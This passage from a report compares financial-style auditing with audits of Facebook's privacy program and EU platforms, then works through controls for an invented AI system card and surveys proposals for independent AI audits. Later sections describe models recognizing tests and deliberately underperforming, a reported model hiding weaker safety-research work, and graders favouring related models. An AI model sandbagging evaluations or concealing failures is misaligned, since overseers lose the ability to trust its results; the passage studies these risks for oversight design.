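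PwC concluded that Facebook's controls had given reasonable assurance of protecting users' information throughout the two years. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* quotes the opinion, which ends with the qualification "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion".

### Why a clean opinion was possible

PwC compared Facebook's controls with a program that Facebook had written, whereas a financial auditor compares a company's controls with COSO's framework and its figures with accounting rules, neither of which the company wrote.

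Suppose a company's program requires every app developer to accept a data policy before receiving users' data. An assessor samples 25 developers, finds that all 25 accepted the policy, and reports that the control works. Some of the developers may still be selling the data, and the assessor may never find out unless the program also includes a control over what developers do with the data once they have it.

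The government's 2019 complaint against Facebook alleged that the company had not maintained a program reasonably designed to address privacy risks, and had done too little about the risks from outside developers. Facebook's controls could have operated exactly as management described them even if the program was inadequate. Heavy redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell how closely PwC examined Facebook's oversight of developers.

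The assessments were also narrow in scope. Facebook read the order as covering only Facebook, Inc., so PwC left out acquired companies that continued to operate independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. After receiving the assessments, the FTC had to write to Facebook in June 2015 and again in June 2017 to ask how they had dealt with acquisitions. PwC addressed its replies to Facebook, its client, and the 2017 reply mostly confirmed that Facebook's description matched PwC's report. The exclusion does not explain the Cambridge Analytica failure, which concerned Facebook's own service.

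### The 2019 order

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order. The new order took effect in April 2020, after a court approved the settlement, and much of it resembles Sarbanes-Oxley.

A board committee of independent directors oversees privacy, much as an audit committee oversees accounts, and must meet at least four times a year, according to Security Magazine. Only this committee can remove the compliance officers who run the privacy program. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify to the FTC every quarter that the company is following the program, and every year that it is complying with the whole order. Anyone who signs a false certification faces personal civil and criminal penalties, according to the FTC (2019).

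The order also changed the criteria by listing what the privacy program must contain, including a documented review of every new or modified product before launch, so Facebook could no longer define the whole program itself. According to the FTC's announcement, the assessor must rely on its own fact-gathering and sampling.

Facebook chose the consulting firm Protiviti to do the assessments, and the FTC's staff and the Justice Department approved the choice. Protiviti is not a public accounting firm and does not offer attestation services, according to its *Privacy Consent Order Response Services* (2023). Its first assessment covered the six months to April 22, 2021 and ran to more than 230 pages. Swift (2021) reported in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* that Protiviti did not rely on management's assertions and used principles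 from NIST, the US standards agency.

Protiviti found that the foundations of an effective program were in place, but their "maturity and completeness" varied and "substantial additional work" was necessary. Facebook (2021) told the FTC that it was responding to three general findings by making its privacy staff more independent, improving its documentation and automating more of the work. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer, told Swift that Protiviti's was the first six-month assessment under a 20-year order.

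Protiviti was more critical than PwC had been, probably in part because of the new criteria and independent testing. It may also have found more to criticize because Facebook had rebuilt its program from scratch, and a six-month-old program will have gaps. An assessor that has FTC approval and starts work after a $5 billion penalty also has less reason to reassure anyone.

### What the FTC alleged in 2023

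In May 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the order again, alleging that Meta (formerly Facebook) had failed to establish an effective privacy program. Its *Order to Show Cause* relied heavily on Protiviti's report, and the supporting document has more than 1,000 numbered paragraphs on the gaps and weaknesses that Protiviti found.

It also alleged that Facebook made two false statements to users. In April 2018 Facebook announced that apps would lose access to the data of anyone who had not used them for 90 days, but some apps continued to receive data until June 2020. Facebook also promised that children using its Messenger Kids app could talk only to contacts their parents had approved, but coding errors allowed children to join some group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved. One of these errors lasted from June 2018 to July 2019.

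Both promises were specific enough to test. Someone could have left an app unused for 91 days and checked whether data still reached it, or tried to add an unapproved contact to a child's group chat. These tests would have checked the product itself, while a review of the privacy program would mostly have checked whether staff followed the approval process.

The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. It also proposed to stop Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps or weaknesses. Because the assessor's findings could then block a release, Meta would have a much stronger reason to dispute every one.

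The American Action Forum, a US policy group, objected that the FTC was relying on an early report when a newer one was probably only months away. Meta's lawyer told the FTC at a hearing that the company "vigorously" disputed the allegations (FTC, 2024). Since then, much of the dispute has been about whether the FTC can change the order at all. An appeals court returned that question to a district judge in 2025 (MediaPost, *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*). In April 2026, the government was still opposing Meta's attempt to stop the proceeding (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026).

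The case therefore provides very little evidence about whether a chief executive's signature makes privacy reports more accurate. Zuckerberg's quarterly certifications were due to start at the end of 2021, according to Swift. Protiviti's first assessment and both alleged false statements came before that, and the FTC did not accuse anyone of a false certification in its 2023 conclusions.

Penalties can also come very late. On October 21, 2026, a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion after a jury found that it had deceived users about privacy and content, according to the Associated Press's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion over Cambridge Analytica breach* (2026). The order came almost 11 years after Facebook's executives learned what Cambridge Analytica had done.

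### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act sets rules on illegal content, advertising, the protection of children and other matters. Under Article 37, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply. They must also publish the auditor's report. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) links the audits to long-running doubts about whether platforms' own data is reliable.

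The European Commission's detailed rules for the audits require reasonable assurance, as a financial audit does. The auditor gives a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation, and also gives an overall verdict. If a verdict is not positive, the auditor must recommend how to comply. Some reports closely resemble Sarbanes-Oxley reports. Google's first report for YouTube, for example, begins with management's list of the provisions it had complied with, followed by the accountants' report.

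KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it has an interest in how well the system appears to work.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall verdicts | 16 | 19 |
| Fully positive overall verdicts | 0 | 1 |
| Individual obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
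| Individual obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall verdicts look much worse than the individual ones because a single failed obligation is normally enough to make the overall verdict negative. If a platform had 50 obligations and each had an independent 6% chance of a negative verdict, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95%. Real failures are not independent, but the calculation shows why the overall verdict hardly distinguishes a careful platform from a careless one. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, one failure can also decide the result, but only if it is a material weakness.

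The fall in negative verdicts from 11% to 6% may overstate progress, because four platforms were new in the second round. The percentages also leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so a platform's figures can improve if its auditor stops judging the hardest ones.

Auditors also treated similar facts differently. In the second round, X (formerly Twitter) had no negative verdict on any obligation, but its auditor gave a negative overall verdict because the Commission had so many investigations open. Facebook and Instagram received no overall verdict for the same reason.

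### What the auditors declined to judge

Holznagel read most of the first-round reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) and found that the auditors had avoided much of the difficult work. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and two other social media platforms, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn.

In its audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions that the Commission was investigating, including the duty to assess risks to society. EY explained that the investigations might produce contrary evidence, though it also stated that Facebook had cooperated fully. KPMG skipped six provisions in its audit of TikTok. Holznagel points out that nothing in Article 37 allows this, and that an audit is especially useful where a regulator suspects a violation.

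The auditors also gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithms. Recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see, are among the main sources of the risks the act addresses. EY did review some of YouTube's code, for example to check that the main factors in its recommendations matched the public description. That check can establish whether the description is accurate, but it doesn't assess whether the recommendations are harmful.

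A more basic problem was that the European Commission defines "audit criteria" as the criteria against which the auditor assesses compliance, without specifying what they should be. For Facebook, EY used the text of the law as its criteria and added "management's definition" of a vague term where Meta had one. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide users' complaints in a "timely" way, which Meta defined as 72 hours. Platforms must also suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Meta's definition started at seven violations in a year, with a 24-hour block as the penalty, which Holznagel called "surprisingly infringer-friendly". An auditor who accepts the definition can confirm that Facebook blocks people after the seventh violation, but the law may require it to act after the third.

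EY had some basis for this approach. The Commission's rules tell auditors to take account of the platform's own benchmarks, and accounting firms are understandably reluctant to decide what a new law means before any court has. Holznagel accepts that the rules are ambiguous but argues that auditors must interpret the law if their job is to assess compliance with it. Auditors would then sometimes disagree, which Holznagel regards as useful while the law's meaning is unsettled.

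X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, showed that a more demanding audit was possible. The law requires terms of service in plain language, so FTI ran readability tests and published the benchmark. It also audited X's risk assessments while the Commission was investigating them, and reported that it had seen no evidence that X had carried them out robustly and effectively. FTI found many more problems than the other auditors, but Holznagel notes that X may have complied less than other platforms.

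### Criteria, scope and access

| Assessment | Source of the criteria | Limits on scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC on Facebook, 2015–2017 | Facebook's management | Left out independently run acquisitions | Controls effective |
| Protiviti on Facebook, 2020–2021 | FTC order and NIST principles | First six months of a new program | Foundations in place, substantial gaps |
| EY on Facebook, first EU round | Text of the law and Meta's definitions | No conclusion on 14 provisions, no assurance on algorithms | Few substantive failures reported |
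| FTI on X, first EU round | Text of the law and some benchmarks of FTI's own | Covered risk assessments under investigation | Many failures |

The assessors who used outside criteria, or some of their own, found more problems. Four assessments of two companies are too few to show that the criteria were the cause, but it is easy to see how they could be. Suppose an AI developer writes that its model "reliably" refuses dangerous requests and defines "reliably" as refusing 90% of the prompts in its own test. An auditor who measures 93% can confirm the claim, even though a reader may have assumed something closer to 100%.

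Company-written definitions are much less harmful if readers can see them. Holznagel could criticize the seven-violation threshold because the EU audit report disclosed it. By contrast, EPIC had to file a freedom-of-information request to get PwC's 2017 assessment, and the copy it received was redacted. Protiviti's report was so heavily redacted that even the number of interviews was missing, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. Under a 2019 Supreme Court decision, the FTC had to accept Facebook's confidentiality claims unless it could prove that Facebook did not treat the information as confidential. An AI developer will have good reasons to hide some details of its weapons-related tests, but those reasons rarely apply to the definition of a word like "reliably".

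The scope of an assessment can also determine its result. An assessor who starts from management's list of controls will tend to miss a risk that management left off the list. Starting from where harm could happen is slower, but it would have led assessors to the app developers at Facebook and to the unfiltered contractor chats at Anthropic.

The Digital Services Act entitles auditors to all relevant data, and EY reported no limits on its work at Facebook but still gave no conclusion on the 14 provisions. Besides access, an auditor needs a duty to reach a conclusion and enough expertise to defend it. The auditors of Zalando, an online clothing shop, dealt with weak evidence more usefully. They never found its controls sufficient to support an opinion, so they tested the results directly. Where the evidence was still too thin, they stated that they could not reach a conclusion.

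Platforms did worst on some of the more concrete duties. In the second round, 43% of reports gave a negative verdict on the duty to tell people promptly what was decided about content they had reported and how to appeal. Auditors gave no negative verdicts on recommendation systems, where the standard is vaguer. A year earlier, they had disclaimed any assurance on the algorithms. An AI developer that wants a clean opinion would have a similar reason to keep its safety claims vague, unless the auditor had to publish a list of the claims too vague to test.

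## A control system for one system card, worked through

Suppose a developer releasing a model called Alder writes in the system card: "Alder scored 43% on our biological-risk test. Our danger threshold is 80%, so the model is below the threshold." The developer, the model and the figures are made up for this example.

The test has 200 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, and a computer program grades the answers. The developer runs the test five times and averages the results, so 43% means Alder got 86 questions right on average. The threshold is the average score of virologists the developer hired to take the same test. Under the developer's release rule, a model that scores 80% or more may go on sale only with extra safeguards against biological misuse. Alder scored below 80% and goes on sale without those safeguards.

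### Six assertions in two sentences

Like a revenue figure, the claim about Alder makes several assertions at once, and each can fail separately.

| Assertion | What could go wrong | Control | Evidence kept | Auditor's test | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the released one | Engineers change the model after the test | Release software compares the two versions and blocks a mismatch | Digital fingerprints of both versions | Take a new fingerprint from the running system | Head of release engineering |
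| The card reports all planned runs | Staff leave out runs with high scores | Staff file a plan before the first run, and software numbers every run | Dated plan, log of all runs, including failed ones | Compare the log with computing bills | Head of evaluation |
| The model performed at its best | The model refuses, runs out of time or lacks tools | A specialist outside the team approves the settings | Settings, refusals, full transcripts | Give an outsider two weeks to raise the score | Specialist in the risk function |
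| The grading was correct | The program rejects right answers | Experts regrade a sample without seeing the program's grades | Answer key, both sets of grades | Have other experts regrade a new sample | Lead expert grader |
| The figure was copied correctly | Someone copies a number from the wrong row | A second person traces the figure to the log | Link from the card to the run records | Recalculate the score from the log | Editor of the card |
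| The release decision followed the rule | Managers move the threshold after seeing the score | The risk function fixes the rule before the first run and can stop the release | Dated rule, minutes, objections | Compare the decision with the rule and the dates | Head of risk |

The digital fingerprint in the first row is a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the code. Abraham and Bucknall report that Replicate, which hosts models, already identifies each version by its hash and keeps old versions available. Of the nine developers they studied, only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated, and some of its figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest scores from several internal versions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", but customers' software calls a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07",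 and the card doesn't link the two.

The comparison also has to cover the software around the model. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) proposes a separate hash for each component, including the standing instructions, the tools and the documents the model can search. It keeps this check separate from tests of the model's answers because a system can still pass those tests after a component has changed.

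Developers often test a variant they have trained not to refuse, so its hash will differ from the released model's. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, recommends testing models both with and without safeguards. It notes that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with safeguards on two such tests. Alder's developer therefore tests both versions and reports the higher score.

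An outsider has little reason to trust a hash that the developer supplies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes secure hardware that could confirm that a model is the same in training, testing and use, but says the technology was not yet ready for production. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) adds that such a system does not protect against a provider that controls all of it. Alder's auditor should therefore calculate the hash on the running system.

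The log of runs matters because a single run can be important. In an invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs but scores 68.8% in its best one. Leaving out that run would lower the average only to about 45%, but it would hide how close the model sometimes came to a dangerous score. Computing bills, the closest equivalent here to the second entry in double-entry bookkeeping, are a useful check on the log because they include the cost of runs that staff have deleted from it.

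The hardest assertion to test is that the model performed at its best. An auditor can show that Alder could have scored higher, but can't rule it out. In the same invented example, better supporting software raises the model's average to 52.6%. With more computing time and the best of five attempts, the average rises to 63.7% and the top score to 81.9%. Against Alder's threshold, the model would pass on any of the averages but fail on the top score. The rule therefore has to specify the settings, and whether the average or the best run counts, before anyone sees a score. If an outside specialist then spends two weeks on Alder and gets it to 46%, the developer probably made a fair effort, but a result of 70% would mean it didn't.

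For tests that a program grades, McCaslin and colleagues ask the developer to state whether it compared the program with human graders and how well they agreed. Their sample wording gives a correlation of about 0.8 on a tenth of the answers. But a correlation can miss the most important error here, which is grading too strictly and making the model look less capable than it is. A program that is equally too strict with every answer will still rank the answers as the human graders do. The developer should therefore also report how often the program rejects answers that the human graders accept.

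The copying control would suit the handoff of scores to OpenAI's central team. It takes the least work of the six because software can insert the figure directly from the log.

The order of events matters most for the release decision. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state whether they set the threshold before or after the test, how long they had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant. Their standard covers only reporting, so a developer could meet all 28 criteria with a bad test.

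### What to record about the test

The evidence in the table helps an auditor, but most readers of a system card will never see it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers publish the context of each evaluation, either separately or inside the system card. An audit card covers six features, and for each one the evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

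Staufer and colleagues rated how much developers and outside evaluators disclosed in 20 reports on advanced models, published between October 2023 and February 2025. For each feature, a report got 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The last column shows what Alder's developer might write.

| Feature | Average rating | Possible entry for Alder |
|---|---|---|
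| Who the evaluators are | 0.75 | Four employees and a virologist, none of whom helped train Alder |
| What they evaluated | 1.25 | The release version and a variant that does not refuse, with their hashes |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 | 200 questions, five runs, graded by a program, with 100 answers regraded by experts |
| Access and resources | 0.35 | Full access to the model for three weeks, with a fixed computing budget |
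| Integrity of the process | 0.15 | The developer chose and paid all the evaluators, and their bonuses do not depend on the release date |
| Review | 1.10 | The risk function reviewed the method, and readers can send corrections to a named person |

The reports did worst on access and integrity, which readers need to know about to judge whether the evaluators were free to find a problem. Only seven described the evaluators' access or resources. Three covered how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, mostly for people hired to take the tests for comparison. Current system cards are much longer than most of these reports, so the ratings may be out of date.

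None of the 20 reports explained what would make its results obsolete. For Alder, the entry could be one sentence: "This result no longer applies if we train the model further." It would remind both the engineers and readers that more training requires another test.

Audit cards do not show whether their entries are true. A report can get full marks without a review if it discloses and justifies the omission. Staufer and colleagues recognize that the disclosures would still need verification, which the six controls are meant to provide.

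### When an error in a safety claim is material

A safety claim usually supports a decision, so reviewers can judge materiality by that decision instead of by an accountant's dollar threshold. An error or omission is material if correcting it would change the decision or how a reasonable reader uses or restricts the model.

Suppose an auditor recalculates Alder's score and gets 47%. The error is not material, because the model is still 33 points below the threshold instead of 37, and the developer would still have released it without the extra safeguards. If the released version actually scores 81%, however, the error is material because the rule required those safeguards.

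The second part of the definition covers cases such as a true score of 78%. The developer would make the same decision, but a customer who runs a biology service might want its own safeguards for a model two points below the threshold. A regulator might also expect the next version to cross it.

The size of the error alone does not determine whether it is material. In another invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a panel of experts considers scores of 45% to 65% moderately concerning and possibly a reason for more monitoring. If Alder's developer had adopted that scale, the correction from 43% to 47% would have moved the model into the moderately concerning range, so the error could have been material.

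Chance can also push a score across the threshold. If the 200 questions are a random sample of those the developer could have asked, a score of 81% has a margin of error of about five points either way. Alder could easily have scored 78% on a different set of questions. The rule should account for this margin in advance, so that the developer can't invoke it after seeing the result. A cautious rule would require safeguards whenever the top of the margin reaches 80%, which for this test means any score of about 74% or more. A model at 47% would still pass, since the top of its margin is about 54%.

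Omissions can't be measured by size. If the developer didn't mention that Alder refused to answer 60 of the questions, the 43% figure could be accurate and still mislead readers, because someone who got around the refusals might get many more right answers.

### Grading two errors and writing the certificates

The two recalculated scores come from different control failures, which need different grades.

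In the first case, experts regrade 100 of Alder's 1,000 answers before publication. The procedure accepts the grading program if the experts disagree with it on no more than ten. They disagree on four, all correct answers that the program rejected because they used different units. The lead expert signs, and the card is published with a score of 43%. Internal auditors later have all 1,000 answers regraded and get a score of 47%.

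Everyone followed the procedure, so the problem is in its design. To grade the deficiency, the auditors ask how large an error the control could have missed. If the experts had disagreed on ten answers in the sample, the program could plausibly have been wrong on about 15% of all answers, by the arithmetic auditors use for sales records. Alder's true score could then have been as high as 58%, which is still far below 80%, so the auditors grade this as a plain deficiency.

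The same control would be a material weakness for a model with a published score of 70%, because it could miss a true score of 85%. The developer should therefore accept fewer disagreements as the published score approaches the threshold.

In the second case, engineers train Alder for two more weeks after the test to improve its answers about science, and release the later version. The only control is a form on which an engineer confirms that the team tested the final model. The engineer signs it without knowing about the extra training. Internal auditors find that the hashes don't match, run the test on the released version and get 81%.

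This is a material weakness, and it would have been one even if the released version had scored 44%. The form depended on what one engineer happened to know, so it gave no real protection against releasing a much more dangerous version.

The chief executive and the head of risk would sign the certificates. For system cards, the certificate should apply to the day of release rather than the last day of the financial year, because that is when people start to rely on the claim. After the first error, the corrected certificate might read:

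> We have corrected Alder's score from 43% to 47%. Our threshold is 80%, so the release decision has not changed. Our check on grading accepted up to ten errors in 100 answers, and we have lowered this limit to three. To our knowledge, the claim contains no other error that would change the decision. Our controls over the claim were effective on the day of release.

Sarbanes-Oxley does not require managers to publish a plain deficiency. Here, though, the third sentence places little burden on the developer, and readers learn from it that the same problem could affect other scores from the same program.

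After the second error, the executives could not call the controls effective:

> We withdraw our statement that Alder is below our danger threshold. We tested an earlier version. The version we released scored 81%, and our rule required safeguards that it did not have. Our controls over the claim were not effective on the day of release because we had no reliable control to make sure that we released the version we tested. We have suspended access to Alder until the safeguards are in place.

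In both certificates, the executives take responsibility for a score, a rule and a set of controls, but they do not certify that Alder is safe.

### Who runs the controls and who tests them

Internal auditors found both errors. They are staff or contractors who check an organization's controls and report to its board rather than to the managers they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares AI developers' options for what the auditors cover, who employs them, how often they work and what they may see.

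At Alder's developer, the evaluation team would run the test, keep the logs and correct mistakes. A separate risk function would approve the test plan, set the threshold and have the power to stop a release. Internal audit would test the six controls but not design, run or sign for any of them. The board would receive the auditors' findings directly and decide whether management's fixes were good enough. The auditors will probably have to come from the few people who understand these tests, including the developer's own safety staff. Gomez and colleagues warn that such people could audit controls they helped design unless the company requires a waiting period first.

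The paper divides audits by scope into those of the model, the systems around it, and governance, meaning who makes decisions and how. Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid longest, but they can miss technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had written risk registers and incident procedures but had left a known software flaw unrepaired. Similarly, a governance audit of Alder would find from the minutes that the right committee had applied the right rule to a score of 43%, but not that the score belonged to another version. The claim therefore needs a model audit of the grading and the model's performance, a systems audit of the version check and run logs, and a governance audit of the release decision.

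In-house auditors know the systems and can work without taking secrets outside the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. A fully outsourced team looks more independent but knows less about the systems and has to receive sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues consider a mixed arrangement the most flexible, with an internal head of audit bringing in outside specialists. For Alder, employees could check the hashes and logs while an outside virologist regraded the answers. The virologist would need to see the questions and answers but not the model.

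Most industries audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so a developer at that pace would release about three models between annual audits. A special review takes six to eight weeks, or up to half the time between releases. The sample audit plan in their paper allots 100 days to testing dangerous cyber capabilities alone. If these are days of one person's work, a team of four would need five weeks.

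Some controls can run more often than others. Software can compare hashes and count runs at every release with almost no human effort. Experts could regrade a sample of answers for each new model, and a larger sample if the model is near the threshold. An annual audit is probably enough for the rules on who may stop a release, since these seldom change.

Auditors' access limits how much assurance they can give. Alder's auditors could learn from its policies that a release rule exists, and interviews might reveal the two extra weeks of training. But they would need the model files and test logs to establish which version was tested and what the other one scored. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors examine such material in an environment with no outside connection and no way to copy files. If a developer refuses even that, they suggest that the auditors give only limited assurance and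 explain what they couldn't see.

One precedent is METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. METR, an evaluation group, relied mostly on the company's answers to detailed questions rather than on the sensitive evidence itself. A similar review could have found that Alder's grading limit was too loose, but it could not have produced the 47% figure.

### Judgments that nobody can recalculate

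An auditor can recalculate the 43% but not the 80% threshold, which depends on a judgment that a model is not dangerous if it does worse than a typical virologist. People can reasonably disagree with that judgment, since a model that scores 60% might still greatly help a beginner who would score 20%.

Such a judgment is easier to criticize if the developer fixes the threshold in advance and publishes any serious disagreement. The executives could also certify only the score and present the threshold as their opinion. An auditor could then confirm that the developer had followed the procedure without appearing to endorse the threshold. This would not help with a bare conclusion that the overall risk is "low", because it contains no score to certify.

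### Models that recognize a test

The 43% could be too low even if all six controls worked perfectly, because Alder might have recognized the test and deliberately given wrong answers. The log would record those answers accurately, and the experts would correctly mark them wrong.

Current models can often recognize tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate a test as more test-like than a transcript of real use about 89% of the time. The two weakest would do so 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Within each company's model family, the newest did best. These results measure how well models recognize tests when asked directly, not how often they consider it unprompted. The real-use transcripts came from public collections, which may differ from a developer's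 own traffic.

The evidence on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including some in which they controlled a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its written reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference, and a model suspected half its tests, the developer would measure unsafe behavior in about 31.5% of episodes, while the rate in real use would be 39%. But the episodes with suspicion may have differed from the others in other ways. In one such episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test where the correct response was to refuse, then carried out the instruction anyway.

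Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of test recognition next to each result. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues for narrower safety claims wherever there is evidence that a model behaves differently in tests and in use. Alder's developer could still write that the model scored 43% in its tests, but it would need good evidence that the model was trying before concluding that Alder lacks the knowledge to do better.

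Reading the model's reasoning provides some of that evidence, but not enough. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of the transcripts from one evaluation. A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. The control table for Alder should therefore have a seventh row for the assertion that the model behaved during evaluation as it would in use, though the auditor's test of that assertion would be weak.

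### Evidence that models help to prepare

A control that compares two records works only if no one person could have falsified both. Developers now use models to grade answers, search logs and write software, so one model could end up preparing several of the records on which Alder's controls depend. If it did, comparing those records would no longer be an independent check.

A model that misreads a log when it drafts the card may misread it again when it checks the draft. It may also fail deliberately or hide its failures. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

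The developer can keep models out of some steps. An ordinary program can calculate hashes and copy scores from the log to the card the same way every time. Computing bills can come directly from the company that supplies the chips. Grading with another developer's model is a partial safeguard. McCaslin and colleagues cite research which found that models favor answers from their own family. On a danger test, that bias would raise Alder's score, which errs on the side of caution, but a grader protecting a related model from restrictions would lower it.

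Auditors could also plant known errors in draft cards and count how many a model catches. Even if it caught 20 out of 20, it could plausibly be missing up to about 11% of errors. And if it recognized the planted errors as a test, its results would be weak evidence of how well it checks real drafts. Gomez and colleagues mention a similar problem with automated auditing, where each tool needs its own oversight, potentially without end.

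People can break that chain by regrading some of the answers themselves, from the original transcripts and without help from a model. But this becomes less reliable as models improve. The virologists who took Alder's test averaged only 80%, so as models approach the threshold, more of the virologists' disagreements with the grading program may be their own mistakes, even with an answer key.

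## Proposals for certified claims and independent AI auditors

In the Alder example, the developer's internal auditors found both errors. Customers and regulators would still have to trust that those auditors had checked thoroughly and that the board had listened. Several proposals since 2024 would have outsiders check safety claims too. Some copy parts of Sarbanes-Oxley fairly directly, while a paper from January 2026 examines what AI auditors would need to see and how much they could conclude from it.

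### Borrowing from financial reporting

NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) contains the proposal closest to Section 404. Public companies that develop or use AI would assess each year whether their controls over AI risk management, documentation and disclosure work, and an auditor would attest to the assessment. Boards similar to the PCAOB would train auditors, check their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. NTIA compiled these ideas from public comments and did not develop them into a plan. PwC, a commenter with an obvious interest in more auditing, called financial reporting the "gold standard". The proposal also covers only public companies, so private developers would be exempt no matter how dangerous their models were.

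*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint on Zenodo, which posts papers without reviewing them, argues that AI developers resemble companies before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. They know more than their readers, profit from good news and report on themselves without outside checks. The paper proposes personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. It would also require developers to disclose features that make a chatbot seem human, and bar them from shifting blame to an AI system by treating it as a legal person.

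The comparison with 2002 is fair, though it would fit many industries that report on themselves. The preprint's argument is weaker where it relies on suicides and psychosis linked to chatbots, because certifying a system card would do little about such harms unless the card made a claim about them.

Jim Germer, whom Accounting Today describes as an accountant and the founder of a company in Florida, responds to the FRONTIER Act in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026). The Act is a federal bill that was introduced on July 23, 2026 and sent to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It would require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit of their compliance with it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Germer calls this a meaningful step but argues that oversight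 begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the work.

An auditor can usually still find an invoice a year later, but may not be able to find the model version that was tested. Nobody can reconstruct a failed run that wasn't logged when it happened. Most of the controls in the Alder example depend on records made at the time.

An auditor also needs a standard to compare the records with. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) proposes a written standard for frontier developers and a corps of auditors to check that each developer follows it. Gadinis thinks the companies have already built much of what this requires. For example, Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But Gadinis writes that "nobody independent checks that the process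 happened."

Gadinis doesn't want a federal agency to write the standard, because a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling left every agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. Gadinis's model is instead the international accounting board, which professional bodies founded in 1973. In 2001 it became independent of the industry that paid for it, with full-time members paid by a separate foundation. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but nothing else.

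That history also shows how much a private standard-setter needs government. The international board remained a club for 25 years, until the SEC refused to recognize its rules unless it changed. AI has no equivalent of the SEC to apply such pressure. A good standard is not enough without good auditors, since the US had an independent accounting standards board for decades before Enron collapsed. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members, so if the SEC now answers to the White House, the PCAOB indirectly does too.

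### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* is much more detailed than any of these. Its lead author is Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief who founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes such audits. The 47 co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which test models for developers, and of the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI. They know the work well, but some of their employers would gain from a larger market for it.

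The paper defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous work by outsiders who verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors must have deep, secure access to information that isn't public. Internal audits and reviews of published documents therefore would not count. The paper treats system cards as the equivalent of financial statements, and it treats safety measures, security measures and records of computing use as the internal controls.

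It recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because an audit can be right about one system and still mislead about the company's risks. A developer may have a well-protected public product and a less protected internal version, as Anthropic did when its bioweapon filters were off in contractors' chats. A small change to a filter after the audit can also make its findings out of date. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and strong protection for customers' accounts does little good if a thief can steal the model.

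Few audits could cover all of this, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that show how thorough an audit was. It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can find | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model, with filters on and off, some internal documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
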